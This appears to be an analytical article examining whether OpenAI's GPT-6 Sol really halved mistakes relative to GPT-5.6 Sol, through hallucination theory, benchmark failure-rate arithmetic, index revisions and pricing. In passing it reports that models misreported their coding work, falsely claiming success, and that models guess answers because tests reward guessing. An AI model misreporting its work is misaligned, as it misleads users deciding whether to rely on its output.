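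Kalai and colleagues could reply that AA-Omniscience is more than a minor extra test. Artificial Analysis lists improvement on it among the notable gains behind GPT-6.1 Sol's higher score on its general Intelligence Index, which OpenAI includes in its results for Astra. The test's penalty for wrong answers therefore affects a prominent ranking, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

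They also acknowledge that real answers don't always fit into three categories. They count a long answer with any falsehoods as one error, much as OpenAI does in its response-level rate, but add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains. Some mistakes also depend on information that the grader doesn't have. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may contain no false statement, so a fact-checking grader could reasonably pass it even though the user could reasonably flag it.

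A model with search still has an incentive to guess, because when it finds nothing useful online, it scores better on most tests by making something up. But Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable, because a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to everything else.

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, discusses the more basic problem of what counts as true. It uses a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala that defines a fact as a statement that could appear in a given collection of documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

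The 2025 paper concerns false statements, and its minimum error rates apply under both definitions because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains errors, and a model that repeats a popular myth from it is faithful to its sources but wrong about the world. Both OpenAI's test and AA-Omniscience should count that as a mistake. The theory explains why models guess, but we can't use it to work out how much GPT-6 Sol's error rate fell.

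### How to check the claim directly

To check the claim directly, testers would give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol the same questions, at the same effort level and with the same tools. They should finalize the questions before either model answers, and shouldn't choose them because one of the models had failed on them. They should also specify the exact version of each model.

Testers would need to report results for everyday and specialist questions separately, because an average could hide a difference like the one in Luna's August results. Running each set at low and max effort, with and without search, would show under which conditions GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes. The testers would also have to give both models the same standing instructions.

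The grader shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and people should check a sample of its verdicts for each model. For short questions, the testers should publish how many answers each model got right, partly right and wrong, and how many times it abstained, so that readers can calculate any of the measures above. For longer answers, the testers should also report how many factual statements there were and how many were false.

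The results also need confidence intervals, which show how much the measured reduction could vary by chance. Suppose the old model gets 30% of the questions wrong and the new one 15%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

| Number of questions | Measured reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 26% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40% to 58% |
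| 6,000 | 50% | 46% to 53% |

With 200 questions, the testers couldn't tell whether mistakes had fallen by half or by a third, but with 1,000 they could. Comparing the models question by question would probably reduce the uncertainty further, because the two models are likely to fail on many of the same questions.

An outside tester could do all of this with public or newly written questions. OpenAI would have to run the flagged conversations itself to protect users' privacy, but it could publish the counts without releasing the conversations.

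## Does GPT-6 Sol also fail at fewer tasks?

GPT-6 Sol probably completes slightly more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't halve the number of failures, such as broken programs or botched spreadsheets. Digital Matters reported the day after the launch that GPT-6 Sol scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, against 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna scored two points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna on the firm's coding index.

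### OpenAI's own task results

OpenAI's launch results for work tasks come from tests of agents, which are models that use software to carry out multi-step jobs. AutomationBench tests agents on business workflows that run across 47 software tools. Agents' Last Exam consists of long assignments from professional work. In FrontierCode, the agent changes the code of a real software project, and the grading depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. DeepSWE also tests software engineering. In OSWorld 2.0, the agent operates a desktop computer.

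All the figures in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* are for Sol, and OpenAI compared nearly all of them with figures for Anthropic's Claude models.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Sol (effort) | Claude model (effort) | Sol's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | higher than Claude (xhigh) | Opus 5 (max) | 91% lower |
| Agents' Last Exam | 56.4% (max) | Opus 5, highest score, below 56.4% | 60% lower |
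| FrontierCode | level with Claude | Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | "much lower" |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8% (max) | Fable 5, highest score, 69.9% | about 80% lower |
| OSWorld 2.0 offline | 60.5% (xhigh) | Opus 5, 60.3% (medium) | roughly 80% lower |

These are mainly claims that Sol scores about the same as a more expensive model at a lower cost per task. That helps customers choose between two companies, but it is only weak evidence about whether Sol improved on the model it replaced.

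The comparisons also use different Claude models and settings. On Agents' Last Exam and DeepSWE, OpenAI compared Sol with the Claude model's highest score. On OSWorld, OpenAI used Opus 5 at medium effort, so it may well have scored higher at a more expensive setting. OpenAI used Fable 5 for DeepSWE but the newer Fable 5.1 for FrontierCode.

The summary mentions GPT-5.6 Sol for only one of the five, FrontierCode. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol "improves substantially" over GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode but gave no figure.

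### What a halving would have required

A benchmark score can be turned into a failure rate by subtracting it from 100. The ratio between the new and the old failure rate is then

(100 − new score) / (100 − old score).

A ratio of 0.5 means the new model fails half as often. Since GPT-6 Sol's scores are known, we can also use the formula to calculate what GPT-5.6 Sol must have scored if GPT-6 Sol halved its failures. The last column shows what GPT-5.6 Sol must have scored if failures fell by one fifth instead.

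| Benchmark | GPT-6 Sol failed | GPT-5.6 Sol's score if failures halved | GPT-5.6 Sol's score if failures fell by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 43.6% | 12.8% | 45.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 61.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 offline | 39.5% | 21.0% | 50.6% |

The scores in the third column are far too low to be plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the best models available when it came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 59 points on the July version of the Intelligence Index, one point less than Fable 5. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts it about two points behind Fable 5 on the firm's Coding Agent Index in early September. Fable 5 solved 69.9% of the DeepSWE tasks, so a model that nearly matched it on other coding work is unlikely to have solved only 37.6%.

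For GPT-6 Sol to have failed half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to fail seven out of eight. That would be surprising for such a well-regarded model, though a new and difficult test can separate models that score similarly on other tests.

OpenAI has published OSWorld 2.0 scores for both models, but probably not under the same conditions. Its launch post for Astra gives GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 60.5%. With these scores, the formula gives a ratio of 1.15, which would mean that GPT-6 Sol fails 15% more often. However, OpenAI got GPT-5.6 Sol's score from simulations of how long each task takes, and GPT-6 Sol's from an "offline" version of the test, which presumably cuts the agent off from the live internet. The apparent decline may therefore not be real.

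Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did take the test under the same conditions. Astra scored 72.6%, so it failed a fifth fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol (a ratio of 0.80). It also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is OpenAI's best model, so if it cut failures by a fifth, a cheaper model from the same family is unlikely to have cut them by half.

### One point on the Intelligence Index

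Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same tests, which OpenAI did not do in its published comparisons with Claude. GPT-6 Sol scored 48 on the resulting index, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the index were a percentage of tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed at 53% of tasks and GPT-6 Sol at 52%, which is 0.98 times as many. GPT-6 Sol would have needed 73.5 points to halve the failures. The leading model at the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58.

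The index, however, is a weighted average of tests that use quite different scales, not a percentage of tasks completed. The version that Artificial Analysis used in September covered office work, business automation, PDF documents, work in a computer terminal, hard exam questions, research-level physics, scientific programming, long texts and factual knowledge.

Some of the tests produce Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when its work beats another model's. Artificial Analysis reports, for example, that GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 80 Elo points over GPT-6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and counts this as a four-point improvement. On the usual chess scale, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of the time. This compares the quality of the two models' work but doesn't measure how often either model fails.

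Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in its index, which changes every model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 points in July, 61 in early September and 47 on 22 September, although the model itself had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine tests for early September. By October, Artificial Analysis had dropped at least two of them, a banking test and a set of graduate-level science questions, and had replaced others with harder tests.

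A new mix of tests can also change the gap between two models' scores. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 in early September. By the end of the month Astra was about six points ahead, because the newer tests suited it better. A different mix could also have widened GPT-6 Sol's one-point lead to three points or put it slightly behind.

Part of that one point may come from Sol's improved factual reliability. The index includes AA-Omniscience, on which the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 60%. The October version of the index gives that rate a weight of 5% and accuracy on the same test a weight of 10%. With these weights, the drop in hallucinations would add 1.6 points to the total. Accuracy may have fallen by about three points, which would subtract 0.3. The rest of the index would then have stayed flat or slipped slightly.

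The September weights may have been different, and because of rounding, a reported gap of one point could be anything from just over zero to almost two. Even so, the calculation makes it hard to argue that there was a large improvement at work tasks despite the flat score.

The research group Epoch AI has its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol would probably score between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, a range of four points. These scores can't be converted into failure rates either, because the index isn't scored out of 100.

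Lee also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record. Astra ranks above Fable 5.1 overall, but its software engineering score of 164 is three points lower than Fable 5.1's.

### Coding, where Luna went backwards

The Coding Agent Index measures a model together with the program it runs in, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The program controls which files the model sees, which commands it can run and when it gets another try, so an update to Codex can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Scores also change when the contents of the index change. GPT-5.6 Sol had 80 points in July and 65 in early September.

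GPT-6 Luna scored only two points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.1 Sol, the model scored three points higher at the xhigh effort setting than at max, even though max allows more reasoning. Luna's two-point drop could therefore come partly from chance or from the choice of setting. It makes a large improvement at programming very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that Luna got worse.

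OpenAI says in its system card that GPT-6 Luna makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna. If that is right, Luna became more reliable about facts while its coding stayed the same or got slightly worse. This is the clearest sign in the published results that the claim about mistakes doesn't apply to other kinds of work.

GPT-6 Sol may have scored about three points lower on the coding index than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. On 3 September, GPT-5.6 Sol was two points behind Astra. At the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra at max effort and three ahead of GPT-6 Sol, which puts GPT-6 Sol five points behind Astra. This comparison assumes that the index stayed the same during September.

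But the index may well have changed, since Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index in those weeks. Digital Matters reports a decline only for Luna, which is also evidence against a drop for Sol, and OpenAI's FrontierCode result suggests an improvement. GPT-6 Sol probably codes about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with gains on some kinds of task and losses on others.

### How facts can improve while tasks don't

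If GPT-6 Sol made half as many mistakes of every kind, its benchmark scores would have risen a lot. Suppose a job takes 30 steps, the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The model then completes 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%, of its jobs. If the error rate per step falls to 1%, it completes 74%, so its failure rate nearly halves, from 45% to 26%.

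Nothing like that happened on the Intelligence Index, so OpenAI probably didn't count the mistakes that ruin an agent's work. An agent can fail without stating anything false about the world if it misreads the instructions, loses track of a long job, clicks the wrong button or stops too early.

Another example shows how little the overall failure rate may fall. Suppose factual mistakes ruin 10% of an agent's tasks and other problems independently ruin 40%. Together they ruin 46%. Halving the share ruined by factual mistakes to 5% lowers the total only to 43%, a reduction of about a fifteenth.

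Being cautious also helps less on tasks than on questions. GPT-6 Sol did better on AA-Omniscience partly by declining more questions. But an agent that declines to fix a bug leaves the bug in place, and a coding benchmark counts that as a failure, just as it counts a bad fix.

The grading is also often strict. On FrontierCode 2.0, a revised version from October, a code change scores zero if it fails any check it must pass for a maintainer to accept it. A model can remove several faults from a piece of work, leaving its user noticeably less to repair, and still get no credit because one fault remains.

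For the same reason, task scores don't reflect much of the progress OpenAI reported on honesty. GPT-6 Sol misreported its coding work far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. A model that admits it couldn't finish gets the same zero as one that falsely claims success, but the admission is much better for the person deciding whether to use the code.

### Against Claude Opus 5.5

The comparisons between Sol and Claude Opus 5 in OpenAI's announcement were already out of date when customers first read them, because Anthropic had just replaced Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 came out about ninety minutes before Sol and Luna according to Digital Matters, or around an hour before according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI could hardly have rerun its tests in that time, so there is no reason to suspect that it left out the newer model deliberately.

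Opus 5.5 was better and cheaper than Opus 5, which shrinks Sol's advantage. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic cut the price per token by 20% and expected typical work to cost about 40% less, because the model also needs fewer tokens. The table applies the 40% saving to the three comparisons in which OpenAI gave a cost for Opus 5, assuming that Opus 5.5 would only have matched Opus 5's scores.

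| Benchmark | Sol's cost against Opus 5 | Sol's cost against Opus 5.5 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 91% lower | 85% lower |
| Agents' Last Exam | 60% lower | 33% lower |
| OSWorld 2.0 offline | about 80% lower | about 67% lower |

Sol would still have been the cheaper choice on all three. But Opus 5.5 probably scored higher than Opus 5, so Sol's lead on Agents' Last Exam may have disappeared. The comparisons with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also became less relevant because, according to Franzen, Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on several tests of agents at a 60% lower token price.

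On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 had 58 points in late September, ten more than GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Artificial Analysis covered six days after Sol's launch, had 56. Sonnet 5.5 is perhaps the more relevant rival, since Sol sold at the same token price as the previous Sonnet model. But Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured, so its price per token doesn't show how much it cost to run.

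Ten points is a large gap on this index, much larger than the gap between the two generations of Sol. A customer who needed the most capable agent had little reason to choose GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, but one with thousands of routine jobs and a fixed budget might well have done so.

### Was it mainly a price cut?

Digital Matters called the launch "A Price Cut That Arrived Dressed as a Model Launch", and Artificial Analysis's cost figures give this some support. In the firm's September tests, the cost per task fell 47%, from $1.99 with GPT-5.6 Sol to $1.05 with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI had halved the price of every kind of token, so a task would have cost about $1.00 if GPT-6 Sol had used as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol.

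The whole saving came from lower prices per token. GPT-6 Sol used at least as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol for the same work, and may have used slightly more. Customers would have got almost the same result on these tests if OpenAI had halved the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's explanation for the lower prices also fits the criticism. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that the company credited them to better inference (running a finished model) and caching (reusing text the model has already processed). Such improvements can make a model cheaper to run without making it more capable, and OpenAI could perhaps have used some of them with GPT-5.6 too.

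Digital Matters adds that OpenAI measured the discount from a price it had already changed at least twice that year. It also notes that if a request to Sol contains more than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. An agent that accumulates enough notes and files to exceed that limit loses the entire discount on input.

The opposing argument is that doing equal work at half the cost is itself an advance. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*, wrote that "It's hard to overstate how competitive this pricing is", and concluded that nobody had a reason to use GPT-5.6 Terra any more, since it now cost at least as much as GPT-6 Sol. He also noted that OpenAI planned to raise GPT-5.6 prices by 25% in November. GPT-6 Sol's discount would be 60% against those prices.

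The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost also treated the launch as a commercial move. Its article *GPT-6 Sol和Luna上线，打折比梁文锋还狠* ("GPT-6 Sol and Luna launch, with discounts even fiercer than Liang Wenfeng's") described OpenAI as joining a price war ninety minutes after Anthropic's release. Liang founded DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its cheap models.

Lower prices can also reduce failures indirectly. An agent may call a model hundreds of times in one job, and Franzen points out that whether a project is affordable increasingly depends on the number of calls and how much text the agent resends with each one. At half the price, a company can run every job twice and keep the better result, or use the second run to check the first.

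How much a second attempt helps depends on why the model fails. If a model fails at 40% of its jobs and the failures are random and independent, two attempts will both fail only 16% of the time. But if the model can't do 30% of the jobs at all and usually succeeds at the others, a second attempt lowers the failure rate only to about 31%. The company also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded. Programmers often have automatic tests for this, but someone with two market analyses may not be able to tell which one is wrong.

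The criticism of GPT-6 Sol is largely fair when it comes to tasks, since the model did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol for half the money. The criticism goes too far on factual accuracy, because a lower price doesn't make a model give fewer false answers.

### What changed with GPT-6.1 Sol

About four-fifths of the improvement on the Intelligence Index since July came with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points more than GPT-6 Sol and five more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also cheaper to run, at $0.72 per task, even though it wrote 10% to 30% more output. OpenAI had again halved the price of cached input, which helps agents most because they keep sending the same text back to the model.

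| Artificial Analysis test | Kind of task | Gain of GPT-6.1 Sol over GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work in a computer terminal | 12 points |
| GDP.pdf | work with PDF documents | 6 points |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | professional work | 5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | hard exam questions | 5 points |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | longer office assignments | 4 points |
| Coding Agent Index (max effort) | programming | 3 points |

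The largest gain, 12 points, is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent carries out tasks using text commands, as programmers and system administrators do. Even this gain eliminates much less than half of the failures. The best model on the test in late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 67%, so GPT-6.1 Sol scored at most 67% and GPT-6 Sol at most 55%. At those upper limits, failures would have fallen from 45% to 33%, a reduction of 27%. With lower scores the reduction would be smaller, for example 20% if GPT-6 Sol had solved 40% of the tasks.

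The same reasoning gives an even smaller figure for GDP.pdf. The leader there scored 33% in October, so GPT-6 Sol scored at most 27%. A six-point gain would then remove at most about 8% of the failures.

OpenAI's results for the upgrade, GPT-6.1 Sol, look similar. Wheatley reports that it equalled Astra on DeepSWE and beat GPT-6 Sol by more than 7% at using a computer. If that means seven percentage points on the offline version of OSWorld, the failure rate fell from 39.5% to about 32.5%, a drop of 18%. If it means a score 7% higher, the failure rate fell by about 11%.

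This time OpenAI included Opus 5.5 in its comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, at around a third of the cost. On the revised Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis published in October, Opus 5.5 still led overall, 58 points to 55, but the leader varied by test. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 69% of a set of difficult physics problems, compared with 61% for Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks in a terminal, Opus 5.5 led 59% to 58%.

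The difference in cost was much larger than the difference in score. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at max effort and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, although Opus 5.5's tokens were only twice as expensive. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task, but its score fell to 35. At about a dollar per task, GPT-6.1 Sol therefore scored about 20 points higher. This supports OpenAI's approach better than any of the results for GPT-6 Sol.

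The effort setting also mattered more than the model generation. GPT-6.1 Sol's score varied by 10 points between low and max effort on the September index and by 20 on the October one. Customers who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol and chose a lower setting to save more money could easily have got an agent that failed more often than before.

OpenAI has kept improving the Sol line since then without raising its price. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points in November, two more than GPT-6.1 Sol. That matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.
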